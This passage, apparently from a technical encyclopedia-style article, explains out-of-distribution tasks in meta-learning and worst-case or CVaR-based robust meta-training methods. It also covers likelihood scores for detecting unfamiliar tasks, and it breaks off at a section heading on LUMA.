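# Detecting out-of-distribution tasks and falling back safely in meta-learning

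## Meta-learners and the ways a task can fall outside their training

Meta-learning, or learning to learn, is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system on many separate learning problems so that it can later solve a new one from very little data. Each problem is called a task, and may involve estimating a function, classifying a dataset or acting in an environment. The system, called the meta-learner, receives a few labelled examples from a task (the support set, or context data) and must then predict on further inputs from the same task (the query set). Five examples can be enough because the tasks share structure that the meta-learner has already learned in training. When a new task lacks that structure, relying on it can make the meta-learner's predictions worse. Guarding against this requires a way to recognise such a task from its few examples, and a generic method, called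 the fallback, to use instead.

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) provides the standard illustration. Every task is a sine curve with a random amplitude between 0.1 and 5, a random phase between 0 and π, and inputs x between −5 and 5. These ranges define the meta-training distribution, from which the training tasks are drawn. During meta-training, the algorithm repeatedly draws a curve, adapts to a few of its points, and measures the error on other points of the same curve. It uses that error to update the shared weights, so whole tasks serve as the training examples. In meta-testing, the trained learner adapts to new curves, using as few as five points from each.

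Finn and colleagues found that their network could complete a curve even when all the given points lay in one half of the input range, so it had learned that the curves are periodic. An ordinary network trained on all the curves together could not do this. The curves have conflicting values at every x, and fine-tuning on five points made that network overfit.

### Four kinds of learner

Every meta-learner has a learned prior, the assumptions about new tasks that it acquired during meta-training. The kind of learner determines where this prior is stored and whether it could be written down.

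MAML, the method behind the sine result, is a gradient-based meta-learner. It learns starting weights θ from which ordinary gradient descent works quickly. For each training task, it takes a step on the support loss, θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where α is the step size. It then changes θ to lower the query loss at θ′, summed over tasks. A learner that takes only a few short steps from θ ends up near it, so θ acts as a prior. Grant, Finn and colleagues (2018) formalized this connection in *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* by rederiving MAML as approximate inference in a Bayesian model whose top level all tasks share. Because adaptation is plain gradient descent, more data and more steps can still move the learner away from θ. This matters for consistency, the property of reaching the right answer on any task given enough data.

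Other learners keep their weights fixed after meta-training and take the support set as an input. A conditional neural process passes each example through one network, combines the results into a single vector, and feeds that vector and the query to a second network (*A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning*, 2020). Recurrent agents work similarly in reinforcement learning, accumulating observations and rewards in the network's hidden state as they act. A prior-fitted network (PFN) is a transformer whose input is a whole labelled dataset plus a query. In *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021), Müller, Hollmann and colleagues train it on artificial data. They sample a task from a prior and a dataset from that task, then hide some of the labels and train the network to predict them. They prove that the training loss equals the average cross-entropy between the network's prediction and the exact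 Bayesian one, so lowering the loss pushes the network towards Bayesian inference under the chosen prior. TabPFN and TabICL, two PFNs for tabular data, were trained on millions of such datasets, according to *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026).

The designer of a PFN writes the prior as a sampling program, and training can encode that prior closely in the weights. *Universal priors* (2026) compares a pretrained transformer with the exact Bayes estimator in cases small enough to compute, and finds that the gap between them is tiny compared with the error both make. Neural processes offer less assurance. *Conditional Neural Processes* (2018) notes that their predictions need not agree with any single prior over functions, so their assumptions can be inferred only from how they behave.

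A learned optimizer replaces gradient descent's update rule, which subtracts α∇L(θ) from the weights, with a trained network that takes in the gradients and outputs the change to the weights. Each task is an optimization problem, and its data are the losses and gradients so far. The prior is again implicit, and consists of whatever regularities in the training problems, such as the usual steepness of their loss surfaces, the network uses to set the size and direction of a step.

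Scientists use amortized posterior estimators, the last kind, to fit simulators to observations. They draw parameter values from a prior they have specified, run the simulator with them, and train a network to return a probability distribution over the parameters that could have produced a given dataset. For the sine curves, the network would return a distribution over amplitude and phase, whereas a PFN returns one over y. These estimators are called amortized because most of the computation happens once, during training, and each new dataset then takes a single forward pass. PFNs are amortized in the same sense. The prior is explicit here, and it includes the simulator as well as the parameter ranges. A dataset can therefore fall outside training because its parameter values are implausible under the prior or because no setting of the simulator can produce it.

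### Three meanings of "out of distribution"

Researchers use "out of distribution" (OOD) for at least three situations, and a method for one of them may do nothing for another.

Sometimes a query does not belong with its support set, as when a learner given five pictures each of two letters receives a picture of a third. *OOD-MAML* (Jeong and Kim, 2020) extends MAML with fake examples so that the adapted classifier rejects queries from classes absent from the support set. *Meta-Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Density Estimation in Latent Space* (Iwata and Kumagai, 2022) fits a Gaussian mixture to the support set in a meta-learned feature space and scores each query by its density there.

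A support set that was once representative can become outdated as the data drift. For example, a hospital might give a PFN last year's records as its support set and keep using them while its patients change. Nguyen and colleagues study this case and point out that PFNs are vulnerable to it because their synthetic training tasks always draw support and query sets from the same process. Some drifts leave accuracy unchanged, but others can lower it with no sign in the output.

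In the remaining case, the whole task is unlike those in meta-training, though its support and query sets may match each other perfectly. For example, a learner trained on sine curves might be given five support points from a straight line and queries from the same line. A detector that compares queries with the support set will miss the mismatch with meta-training. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2023) distinguish their work from query-level detection on this basis in *Secure Out-of-Distribution Task Generalization with Energy-Based Models*. "OOD task" without further qualification means a task that the meta-training distribution would produce never or very rarely.

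A task can be new without being OOD. Every test curve in the sine experiment is new, including those that are in distribution. Whether a task is OOD depends on what the learner trained on. In *Tractable Uncertainty-Aware Meta-Learning*, Park, Almecija and colleagues (2022) test one learner trained only on sines and another trained on sines and lines. Lines and quadratics are both OOD for the first learner, but only quadratics are OOD for the second.

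### What can change in a task

A task can fall outside the meta-training distribution through its inputs alone. *Bayesian Meta-Learning Through Variational Gaussian Processes* (2021) tests this on sine curves with x between −5 and 10, after training only on x up to 5. The function can also change, slightly or completely. *Learning to Forget for Meta-Learning* (2019) trains on sine curves with amplitudes from 0.1 to 3 and tests on amplitudes from 3 to 5, with similar splits for frequency and phase. The Gaussian-process paper makes a larger change in another test, replacing the sine with a tangent. The noise can change too. Chen and colleagues perturb support points with increasing variance and count heavily scattered support sets as OOD, even though the underlying function is the same.

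In reinforcement learning, Finn and colleagues define a task by its reward, its distribution of starting states and its dynamics, which determine what each action leads to. Their simulated cheetah trained on target speeds between 0 and 2. A target speed of 4 would shift the reward, while a heavier body with a target from the training range would shift the dynamics. Because an agent gathers its own data, a change in dynamics soon changes its inputs too.

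How much damage a shift does depends on what the learner has stored, and linear regression allows an exact look. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) analyses a transformer cut down to one linear attention layer. The inputs have covariance matrix Λ, the label of x is xᵀw, and each task has its own w. After training, and with a long support set, the layer's prediction for a query x is approximately

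xᵀ Λ⁻¹ Λ w.

The factor Λ comes from the task's support set, and the factor Λ⁻¹ was learned in training and is fixed in the weights. They cancel, so the layer predicts correctly even when the task's function, given by w, is unlike those in training. The layer fails when the input distribution changes. If a new task's inputs spread twice as widely, the factor from the support set becomes 4Λ while the one in the weights is still Λ⁻¹, so every prediction is about four times too large.

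Results for larger networks are less clear-cut. *Towards Better Understanding of In-Context Learning Ability from In-Context Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) finds that a full transformer departs from the Bayes-optimal prediction when the functions shift, but departs less when the training tasks are diverse or the shift is small. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) finds that, above a threshold of task diversity, transformers change from a specialised solution to a general one that works on tasks outside the training range. They still fail when the new task's weight vector is orthogonal to all those in training. The type of shift therefore doesn't reliably predict its effect unless one also knows the learner and how diverse its training tasks were.

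### Why the learner gives no warning

Many of these learners report their own uncertainty, and one might expect it to rise on a foreign task. Often it does not, and part of the reason would remain even with perfect computation. Bayes' rule gives

p(task | data) = p(data | task) × p(task) / p(data).

If the prior gives a task zero probability, the posterior does too, whatever the data. The reported uncertainty measures only how much the remaining candidate tasks disagree. Suppose the prior contains only sine curves of period 2π, with observation noise of standard deviation 0.1, and the support set is five points on the line y = x, at x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. No sine curve fits these points well, but one fits much better than the others, so exact inference predicts about −1.7 at x = 5, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The correct value is 5. The poor fit makes p(data) very small, but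 p(data) is only the normalising constant, and dividing by it removes the evidence of misfit from the prediction.

Networks that approximate Bayesian inference add an error of their own. Their training minimises the average loss over simulated datasets, and a dataset that the simulator almost never produces has almost no weight in that average. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks* (2024) explains that errors can be large outside the typical range of simulations because training has not converged there. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* (2025) calls this extrapolation error, to distinguish it from the approximation error that a network makes even on familiar data. When the mismatch between the data and the simulations is severe, the output may no longer correspond to any coherent Bayesian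 update of the model, according to *BayesFlow 2* (2026), a paper on a software library for amortized inference.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, a slower method that samples from the posterior afresh for each dataset, avoids the extrapolation error. It doesn't correct a wrong prior, so it would return the same −1.7 for the sine curves above. The evidence on how badly the networks extrapolate in practice is less settled than the theory might suggest. *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* (2024) cites simple experiments in which the networks show some built-in robustness to a wrong model, and others that suggest the opposite.

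### Benchmarks that are already out of distribution

It is easy to check which sine-curve tasks are in distribution, but harder with image classification. In a "5-way 5-shot" task, the learner gets five labelled images from each of five classes and must classify more images from those classes. mini-ImageNet, one of the most common benchmarks, builds its training tasks from 64 classes and its test tasks from 20 others. Setlur, Li and Smith (2021) argue in *Two Sides of Meta-Learning Evaluation* that this makes the test tasks OOD, although much of the theory that researchers check on such benchmarks assumes they are in distribution.

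They first suppose that both sets of tasks came from one distribution over a larger pool of classes. If the pool were small, thousands of training tasks would cover most of it, as would the test tasks, so the two sets would almost certainly share classes. If the pool were large, thousands of training tasks would include far more than 64 classes. The benchmark fits neither case, because its training tasks use only 64 classes and its test tasks use none of them. Splitting the classes at random does not help, because a meta-learner samples tasks, and only a random split of tasks would ensure that training and test tasks came from the same distribution. However, an unseen class does not by itself make a task OOD. In a benchmark that Setlur and colleagues adapted from photographs of shoes, each task corresponds to a pair of attributes. Sixteen pairs in the test tasks never appeared among the 1,000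 training tasks, yet both sets came from one distribution.

The distinction changes which method looks best. On the shoe benchmark with 50 training tasks, prototypical networks, which assign a query to the class whose average is nearest, reached 77.7% accuracy, against 74.1% for a method that fits a support vector machine to learned features. On mini-ImageNet, the prototypical networks did worse than the other method, reaching 76.2% against 77.7%. Choosing a model also becomes harder, because the validation classes differ from the test classes. On another benchmark, FC-100, the training snapshot with the best validation score was 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the best snapshot available. For comparison, new methods in this field often improve on old ones by 1.5 points or less.

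Twenty test classes can also be too few to rank two learners reliably. Setlur and colleagues compared two learners, whose accuracy over a pool of 120 classes differed by half a point, on 100 random sets of 20 classes. The worse learner scored higher in 15% of the draws. In a comparable test of two ordinary image classifiers on random subsets of their test images, the worse classifier scored higher in 3% of the draws. On a larger benchmark with 160 test classes, no reversals occurred.

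This problem also affects any detector test that treats mini-ImageNet's test tasks as the "normal" ones. A detector that flagged all of them would be correct by Setlur and colleagues' definition, but it would also reject tasks on which prototypical networks classify 76% of the queries correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

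## Meta-training for the tasks on which the learner does worst

A designer can make a meta-learner less fragile, even before adding a detector, by changing what meta-training minimizes. Meta-training usually minimizes the mean loss across training tasks, where each task's loss is the adapted learner's error on that task's query set. A learner can reach a low mean by doing well on common tasks and very badly on a few rare ones. If those rare tasks become common after deployment, the learner's accuracy falls, even though every task still comes from the range it trained on.

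Write ℓ(τ; θ) for the loss on task τ of a learner with weights θ, and p for the meta-training distribution. Besides the mean, meta-training can minimize the maximum, or a quantity between the two called conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the mean loss over the worst share s of tasks:

mean = E_p[ ℓ(τ; θ) ]

worst case = max_τ ℓ(τ; θ)

CVaR_s = E_p[ ℓ(τ; θ) | τ is among the worst share s ]

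With s = 1, CVaR is the mean, and as s approaches 0 it approaches the maximum. (Some papers write α for this share and others write α for 1 − s.)

Suppose a learner has a loss of 0.1 on eight tasks, 1.0 on a ninth and 3.0 on a tenth. The mean is 0.48, the CVaR over the worst fifth is 2.0 and the maximum is 3.0. If a change in the weights cut the largest loss to 2.0 but raised the eight small ones to 0.3, the mean would rise to 0.54, so ordinary meta-training would not favor the change. The CVaR would fall to 1.5 and the maximum to 2.0, so training on either of those would favor it.

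### Minimizing the loss of the worst group

Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020), in *Task-Robust Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, apply the maximum to groups of similar tasks. For sine curves, a group contains all curves whose amplitude lies in an interval of width 0.01. If F_i(θ) is the mean loss in group i, their method, TR-MAML, solves

min_θ max_i F_i(θ) = min_θ max_w Σ w_i F_i(θ),

where the weights w_i are non-negative and sum to one. The two sides are equal because a weighted average is largest when all the weight is on the largest term. The right-hand side suits gradient methods. Each iteration samples some groups and one task from each, then moves θ to lower the weighted loss. It also raises the weights of the sampled groups in proportion to their losses and projects the weights back so that they sum to one. Over time, the groups with the highest losses gain weight at the expense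 of the rest.

In the sine test, about 95% of the training curves had small amplitudes, from 0.1 to 1.05, and the rest had amplitudes from 4.95 to 5. The test curves covered the whole range from 0.1 to 5. With five support points, meta-training for the worst tasks reduced the mean squared error in the worst of 490 groups from 3.89 with ordinary MAML to 2.82, but raised the average over groups from 1.02 to 1.09. With ten points, the worst-group error fell from 2.57 to 1.68 and the average rose from 0.66 to 0.77. These figures come from three runs, and the 95% intervals for the worst group overlap slightly.

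The effect was larger on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, with tasks grouped by alphabet. When the learner had to distinguish 20 characters given one example of each, MAML reached 99.2% accuracy on its usual mix of training tasks but 33.9% on the worst training alphabet. TR-MAML reached 92.2% and 82.4%. On new alphabets, TR-MAML was more accurate both on average (74.3% against 67.6%) and on the worst alphabet (58.4% against 49.7%).

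MAML's task sampling explains much of this. It chose alphabets in proportion to the number of 20-character sets they contain. An alphabet of 40 characters has about 138 billion such sets and one of 25 characters has 53,130, so MAML would sample the larger alphabet 2.6 million times as often. TR-MAML both samples alphabets uniformly and reweights them, and the comparison does not separate the effects of these two changes. Uniform sampling alone might account for a good part of the gain.

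### Minimizing the loss over a tail

The maximum depends on a single group or task, and the learner may be unable to improve on it. *Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Mannor and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of medical treatments in which some deaths are unavoidable. If no weights could lower the loss of 3.0 in the ten-task example, the maximum would stay at 3.0 however much the learner improved on the other tasks. The CVaR over the worst fifth would still fall if the learner improved on the ninth task.

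CVaR is awkward to minimize directly because the worst tasks change as θ changes. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple Yet Effective Strategy to Robustify the Meta Learning Paradigm*, use a standard identity that avoids sampling from the tail:

CVaR_s = min_ξ { ξ + (1/s) E_p[ max(ℓ(τ; θ) − ξ, 0) ] }.

The expectation is now over p, which a program can sample from. The best threshold ξ is the loss that separates the worst share s of tasks from the rest. In the ten-task example, ξ = 1.0 gives 1.0 + 5 × (2.0/10) = 2.0, as before.

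Their algorithm alternates between estimating ξ and improving θ. It draws a batch of tasks, adapts to each support set and computes each query loss. It estimates the threshold as the corresponding quantile of these losses, discards the tasks whose losses fall below it and takes a gradient step on the others. With ten tasks in the batch and s = 0.3, only the three worst affect the weights. The algorithm then draws a new batch, because the step may have changed which tasks are hard. Wang and colleagues prove that it reaches at least a local optimum if the losses are smooth and bounded and the threshold estimate is accurate enough at every iteration.

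Applying this to MAML gives DR-MAML. On the sine test with five points and s = 0.3, its worst-group error was 2.91, close to TR-MAML's 2.82, and its average error was 0.89, better than MAML's 1.02. With ten points, its worst-group error was 1.70 and its average was 0.54. DR-MAML achieved a lower average than MAML despite ignoring most tasks because about four fifths of the test curves have amplitudes above 1.05, compared with only about 5% of the training curves. Minimising the mean error over the training curves was therefore poor preparation for this test, and giving more weight to large amplitudes partly corrected the mismatch. The result is little evidence of how robustness affects average error when training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

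The image results are mixed. On new Omniglot alphabets in the 20-character test, DR-MAML matched TR-MAML's average accuracy but scored 51.0% on the worst alphabet, against TR-MAML's 58.4%. It also had lower accuracy over the worst half of tasks, the measure it was trained to optimize, with 66.4% against 68.5%. On mini-ImageNet, DR-MAML had the highest accuracy both on average (49.4%, against 46.6% for MAML) and in the worst case (47.1%, against 44.7%). That test had only four groups of tasks, though, and Setlur and colleagues' work on small test pools suggests that rankings based on so few may be unreliable.

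Wang and colleagues also compared their hard cut-off with group distributionally robust optimization (Group DRO), which keeps every task but weights each one by the exponential of its loss. With five data points, Group DRO had nearly the same average error on the sines, 0.91, but its worst-group error was 3.57, compared with 2.91 for the hard cut-off. On the mini-ImageNet test tasks, the two methods were within half a point.

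A small batch gives a noisy threshold, and an error in the threshold makes training select the wrong tasks. In *Theoretical Investigations and Practical Enhancements on Tail Task Risk Minimization*, Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) replace each loss in the batch with a narrow bell curve, add up the curves and read the quantile off the smooth total. This technique, kernel density estimation, gave more accurate thresholds than the raw batch in their sine experiment. On mini-ImageNet's test tasks, average accuracy rose from 49.4% to 49.9% and worst-case accuracy from 47.1% to 47.2%. They attribute these small gains to the small batches used there. With s = 0.5, either version must evaluate twice as many tasks during training for the same number of updates.

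Lv and colleagues also bound the expected tail loss R on fresh tasks. If R̂ is the sum of the tail losses in a batch of B tasks, divided by B, and no tail loss can exceed L_max, their bound has the form

R ≤ R̂ + (terms that shrink as B grows) + ((1 − s)/s) L_max.

The bound relates generalization to the spread of losses in the tail, which is why the paper seeks a better threshold. But the bound's last term does not shrink with more tasks, and for s ≤ 0.5 it is at least L_max. Since R cannot exceed L_max, the bound gives no information at the tail shares of 0.5 and 0.3 that the paper's experiments use.

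The fraction of worst cases used in training need not match the fraction that matters later. *CVaR-RMD* (2026) uses CVaR to select metaheuristics, general search procedures for optimization problems, by their mean loss over the worst tenth of problem instances. The selected metaheuristics had smaller tail and maximum losses on all three benchmarks. Their advantage held for other fractions of the worst instances and was largest for the worst twentieth.

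### Generating the hard tasks

CVaR training can only choose among the tasks in its batch. Wang, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Fast Adaptation from Adversarially Explicit Task Distribution Generation*, train a second network to produce hard tasks more often. Their objective is

min_θ max_φ E_{τ∼p_φ}[ ℓ(τ; θ) ], subject to KL(p ‖ p_φ) ≤ δ.

Here φ is the weights of a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns a task drawn from p into another by changing the task's parameters, such as a sine's amplitude and phase. The constraint uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. In the direction used here, the divergence is large when p_φ gives very low probability to tasks that are common under p, so the constraint discourages the flow from producing only a few hard tasks.

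Training alternates between the two networks. The meta-learner first takes a gradient step on tasks from the flow. An update to the flow then makes tasks with above-average loss more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from p. The flow also shows which tasks are difficult. On the sines, it put extra probability on amplitudes from 3 to 5 with phases from 0 to 1.

The resulting learner, AR-MAML, had an average error of 0.459 on ordinary sine tasks, against 0.499 for MAML and 0.479 for DR-MAML. On tasks generated by the trained flow, its error was 0.405, against 0.508 for MAML and 0.499 for DR-MAML. The second comparison favors AR-MAML, because its own training produced the distribution those tasks come from. MAML's error was nearly the same on both sets, so the generated tasks were not much harder for a learner that had never seen them. The ordinary tasks are a fairer test, and AR-MAML's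 advantage on them is smaller and does not hold for every problem. In predicting the motion of a pendulum whose mass and length followed a normal distribution, DR-MAML had the lower error, 0.574 against 0.586 for AR-MAML. The authors also warn that the flow may still miss some hard combinations of parameters.

### Finding hard tasks in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent must act in a task, often for several episodes, before it can learn that the task is easy. Naive CVaR training then discards those episodes. With s = 0.05, it learns from 5% of its data, and its gradient estimates have about 20 times the variance they would have if it used all the data. Greenberg and colleagues tested naive CVaR training on a simulated cheetah whose body mass varied from half to twice the normal value. Its average return over the worst 5% of tasks was 38, compared with 1,072 for VariBAD,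 the ordinary meta-learner it was built on. Its return did not recover with much longer training.

Meta-learning also avoids the biased gradients that are a well-known problem with CVaR in reinforcement learning. Policy-gradient methods reduce noise by subtracting a baseline from the returns, usually a learned estimate of the expected return. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the tail consists of low-return trajectories, and changing the policy changes their probability, so every baseline except the tail's threshold biases the gradient. In meta-learning, the tail consists of tasks, and the policy doesn't affect which tasks are drawn. Greenberg and colleagues prove that, in this setting, no baseline that is independent of the policy's weights causes this bias, so standard algorithms remain usable.

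To avoid this waste, they propose RoML, which samples hard tasks more often and trains on every task it samples. It needs a family of task distributions with adjustable parameters, for example Beta distributions over body mass. After training on a batch drawn from the current distribution, RoML takes the tasks with the lowest returns, typically the worst fifth of the batch, and refits the distribution's parameters to make such tasks more likely. Because the batch no longer follows the original distribution, each task gets a weight equal to its original probability divided by its current one. RoML uses these weights to estimate where the worst 5% of the original tasks begins, so that it targets that tail without drifting towards the single worst case. In some runs, a fixed part of each batch, such as a fifth, still comes from the original distribution.

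RoML raised the average return over the worst 5% of tasks (the tail return) in all 18 comparisons with its baselines, although a few of the gains were tiny. The mean return over all tasks fell in 13 of the comparisons. For a simulated humanoid of varying mass, the tail return rose from 1,283 to 1,378 and the mean fell from 1,645 to 1,580. For a cheetah of varying mass, both rose, the tail return from 1,072 to 1,259 and the mean from 1,558 to 1,581. With another baseline, PEARL, and a cheetah with several varying body properties, the tail return rose by only 8 points, from 800 to 808, while the mean fell by 218.

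The adaptive sampler matters. A cruder version that stored the worst of its first 100 tasks and kept training on them did no better than plain VariBAD in four tests, and was clearly worse in one. RoML also doesn't suit every problem. The designer must know the task distribution and control which tasks the agent trains on, and nearby parameter values should give similarly hard tasks. Sets of image classes, for example, have no natural ordering that would define which tasks are nearby.

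RoML still runs every task it samples. A newer approach, model predictive task sampling, trains a small model to predict losses from task parameters, scores many candidates and runs only those it selects. In *Bridging Risk Approximation Gaps in Model Predictive Task Sampling via In-Context Modeling*, Wen, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out that the predictor fits the current policy's losses, but the selected tasks will train the next policy, and an update can change which tasks are hardest. They show that this lag adds an error term proportional to the learning rate η. Their predictor is a transformer that learns to predict the losses after the next update from the latest batch of tasks and losses. If it captures the local trend, the lag term shrinks to order η², though the predictor's own error remains. They report better difficulty estimates and consistent gains in robust meta-reinforcement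 learning and in robot-control training with randomized physics. The method also speeds up the training of language models on reasoning problems, where it selects prompts of intermediate difficulty instead of the hardest.

### A test against longer ordinary training

Robust training uses more tasks than ordinary training, so it might perform better for that reason alone. *Distributionally robust minimization in meta-learning for system identification* (Rufolo, Piga and Forgione, 2025) tests this possibility. The meta-learner is a transformer that takes 400 steps of a dynamical system's inputs and outputs and predicts the system's response to a new input over 100 steps. The training systems are synthetic, each made of a linear filter, a random nonlinear function and another linear filter, with white noise as the input.

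After 100,000 shared iterations, one copy of the network continued with ordinary training on 32 systems at a time. The other copy was trained on the 32 systems with the highest loss out of every 80 simulated, so s = 0.4. Both networks were then tested on 20,000 new systems, first with white noise as the input and then with an unfamiliar input that jumps at random between two values. The table gives root-mean-square errors, for outputs scaled to a standard deviation of 1.

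| Training | Further iterations | Hours | White noise, all | White noise, worst 40% | Binary input, all | Binary input, worst 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 0.7 million | 29 | 0.070 | 0.129 | 0.223 | 0.547 |
| Ordinary | 0.7 million | 17 | 0.088 | 0.173 | 0.232 | 0.604 |
| Ordinary, equal time | 1.22 million | 29 | 0.075 | 0.141 | 0.342 | 0.810 |
| Ordinary, equal data | 1.75 million | 40 | 0.065 | 0.121 | 0.365 | 0.854 |

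With equal numbers of updates or equal time, robust training was better in every column. With equal data, it was worse than ordinary training on the familiar white-noise tasks, by 0.065 to 0.070 on average and by 0.121 to 0.129 over the worst 40%.

On the binary input, the robust network did far better than the two longer ordinary runs. Rufolo and colleagues attribute this to meta-overfitting, in which the network fits the training tasks so closely that it transfers less well to others. But most of the gap comes from the ordinary network's extra training. After 0.7 million iterations its average error was 0.232, close to the robust network's 0.223, and it got worse only later. Stopping early would have achieved most of the improvement in average error, but knowing when to stop would require examples of the unfamiliar input.

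The choice of tail and the choice of loss also affect the results. Training on the worst fifth of tasks reduced the binary-input error over the worst 40% of tasks from 0.547 to 0.492, but raised the average from 0.223 to 0.252. The robust network was trained with a likelihood that accounts for its predicted uncertainty. Training it on the plain prediction error instead raised its binary-input error to 0.263, which is worse than the 0.232 from ordinary training with the likelihood.

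They also fitted a conventional model, with the correct structure specified in advance, to each of 2,000 white-noise systems. Its median error was 0.023, about half the robust network's 0.045, but its mean error was 0.289 because the fitting sometimes failed to converge. The robust network was therefore less accurate on a typical system but safer overall.

### The limit of the guarantees

For CVaR it is possible to say exactly which shifts the training objective covers. CVaR_s equals the largest mean loss over all task distributions q that satisfy

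q(τ) ≤ p(τ)/s for every task τ.

With s = 0.2, the objective covers any shift that makes no task more than five times as common as before. In the ten-task example, the worst such shift raises the probability of the two hardest tasks from 0.1 to 0.5 each, which gives the CVaR of 2.0. But a straight line has probability zero under a distribution of sine curves, so it still has probability zero after any of these shifts. A learner could therefore have a very low CVaR on sine curves and make arbitrarily large errors on straight lines.

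Other methods also cover only a limited set of tasks, though the sets differ. Collins and colleagues prove a bound for new groups that are mixtures of the training groups. Their sine test falls outside that bound, since no mixture of curves with amplitudes below 1.05 and above 4.95 contains a curve of amplitude 3. The theorem does not explain the improvement on that test or the robust network's lower error on the binary input, which are both experimental findings. The flow behind AR-MAML changes amplitudes and phases within the given task space, and RoML's Beta distributions never produce a cheetah with three times the normal mass. *Bigger Is Safer* (2026) defines the set more abstractly, as all task distributions within a radius ρ of the pretraining distribution, and studies the worst expected loss within it for a one-layer linear transformer. Someone still has to choose ρ before knowing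 the new tasks, although some reinforcement-learning methods train several policies for different amounts of shift and choose among them at test time.

None of these methods flags a task that falls outside its set. Ranking tasks by loss requires query labels, which are available during training but missing after deployment. Wen and colleagues' predictor estimates a task's difficulty without running the task, but in control problems it needs the task's true parameters, such as a body's mass, which a deployed agent usually does not know.

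## Scoring a task by the likelihood of its examples

The labels in a support set are available even after deployment, and they can show that a task is unfamiliar before the learner adapts to it. When five points from a straight line met a prior of sine curves, the evidence of misfit lay in p(data), and Bayes' rule divided it away. A detector can keep that quantity and use it as a task score, a single number that should be higher for OOD tasks:

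score = −log p(y₁, …, y_K | x₁, …, x_K).

The probability is an average over every task the learned prior allows, weighted by each task's prior probability. A high score means hardly any plausible task would have produced these K labels.

For a Gaussian prior the score has a closed form. Let y be the list of support labels, m the labels that the prior predicts on average, and C the covariance matrix of the labels under the prior, with noise included. Then

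score = ½ [ (y − m)ᵀ C⁻¹ (y − m) + log det C + K log 2π ].

The first term is the squared distance between the labels and the prior's prediction, measured in standard deviations and adjusted for correlations between the labels. The determinant measures how widely the prior spreads probability over possible sets of labels, and it depends only on the inputs. It matters most in meta-training, because without it a learner could shrink every distance by increasing the prior's variance everywhere.

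### A linear example

Suppose that y = θx + noise, that the prior for the slope θ is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and that the noise also has standard deviation 0.1. The support set has two points, at x = 1 and x = 2. The prior then predicts labels of 1 and 2, with

C = 0.01 × [ 2 2 ; 2 5 ].

If the labels contain no noise, a true slope of 1.1 gives labels of 1.1 and 2.2 and a squared distance of 0.83, while a true slope of −1 gives labels of −1 and −2 and a squared distance of 333. Only 5% of datasets from this prior would have a squared distance above 5.99, so the second dataset clearly conflicts with the prior. Outside textbook cases, a detector needs a threshold set on real tasks. The distance can also be large for labels that are plausible individually but not together. Labels of 1.2 and 1.8 are each within 1.5 standard deviations of the prediction, but their squared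 distance is 7.3 because no line with a likely slope passes near both.

In a linear model with Gaussian noise of known size, the learner's posterior variance depends on the inputs but not the labels, so it does not rise when the labels conflict with the prior. After two examples, the posterior standard deviation of θ is 0.041 whether the labels came from a slope of 1.1 or −1. With a slope of −1, the posterior mean is −0.67, so at x = 3 the learner predicts −2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.16, while the correct value is −3.

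The score must be computed under the prior, before adaptation, because adaptation hides the conflict between the task and the prior. With ten examples at each of the two inputs, the slope of −1 has a squared distance of 392 under the prior, but the posterior mean is −0.96 and the adapted line fits the labels to within the noise. The score still marks the task as foreign even though the learner has recovered, because it measures unfamiliarity rather than harm.

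Extra examples can also make a modest shift harder to detect. A slope of 0.7 is three prior standard deviations from the mean, so it can add at most 3² = 9 to the squared distance, however many examples there are. The noise adds about 1 per label. With two labels, this task's squared distance averages 8.7, above the 95% limit of 5.99. With twenty, it averages 27.8, but the limit rises to 31.4. If the function has the wrong shape, however, the misfit usually grows with every point.

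### Bayesian meta-learners before LUMA

ALPaCA applies this linear example to learned inputs. In *Meta-Learning Priors for Efficient Online Bayesian Regression*, Harrison, Sharma and Pavone (2018) replace x with features φ(x) from a neural network and perform exact Bayesian regression on the last layer only. Meta-training learns the features and the prior over the last layer's weights together. It cuts off each training dataset at a random point and minimizes the loss on the labels that follow. This loss has the same distance and determinant terms as above.

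ALPaCA's predicted variance also doesn't depend on the labels. On sine curves, Harrison and colleagues found that five examples brought this variance close to zero. Five points from a straight line at the same inputs would produce the same variance. A designer could compute the likelihood score from ALPaCA's prior, but the paper's experiments, on curves, simulated robots and human lane changes, measure only how well the model predicts tasks from the family it trained on. The score also wouldn't account for how unusual the inputs are. *Continuous Meta-Learning without Tasks* (2019), a later paper that builds on the method, points out that ALPaCA models only the labels given the inputs and assumes that the inputs have the same distribution in every task.

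Two extensions of MAML represent uncertainty with several adapted models instead of a formula. *Probabilistic Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Finn, Xu and Levine, 2018) introduces PLATIPUS, which draws starting weights at random from a learned Gaussian and adapts each draw by gradient descent. *Bayesian Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2018) introduces Bayesian MAML, which keeps a fixed set of five or ten models. Each model's update combines a weighted average of all the models' gradients with a term that pushes the models apart to keep them from becoming identical.

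Both papers address ambiguity, where several familiar tasks fit the same few examples. They tested their uncertainty estimates through active learning, where the learner requests the labels it is least sure about, and both outperformed the baseline. However, the models may not disagree on an OOD task, since they can all adapt towards the same wrong function. A further weakness of PLATIPUS, noted in *Uncertainty in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning using Variational Inference* (2019), is that it adapts only the mean of its weight distribution to a new task, not the variance. The PLATIPUS paper itself calls the variance estimate "relatively impoverished".

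### LUMA

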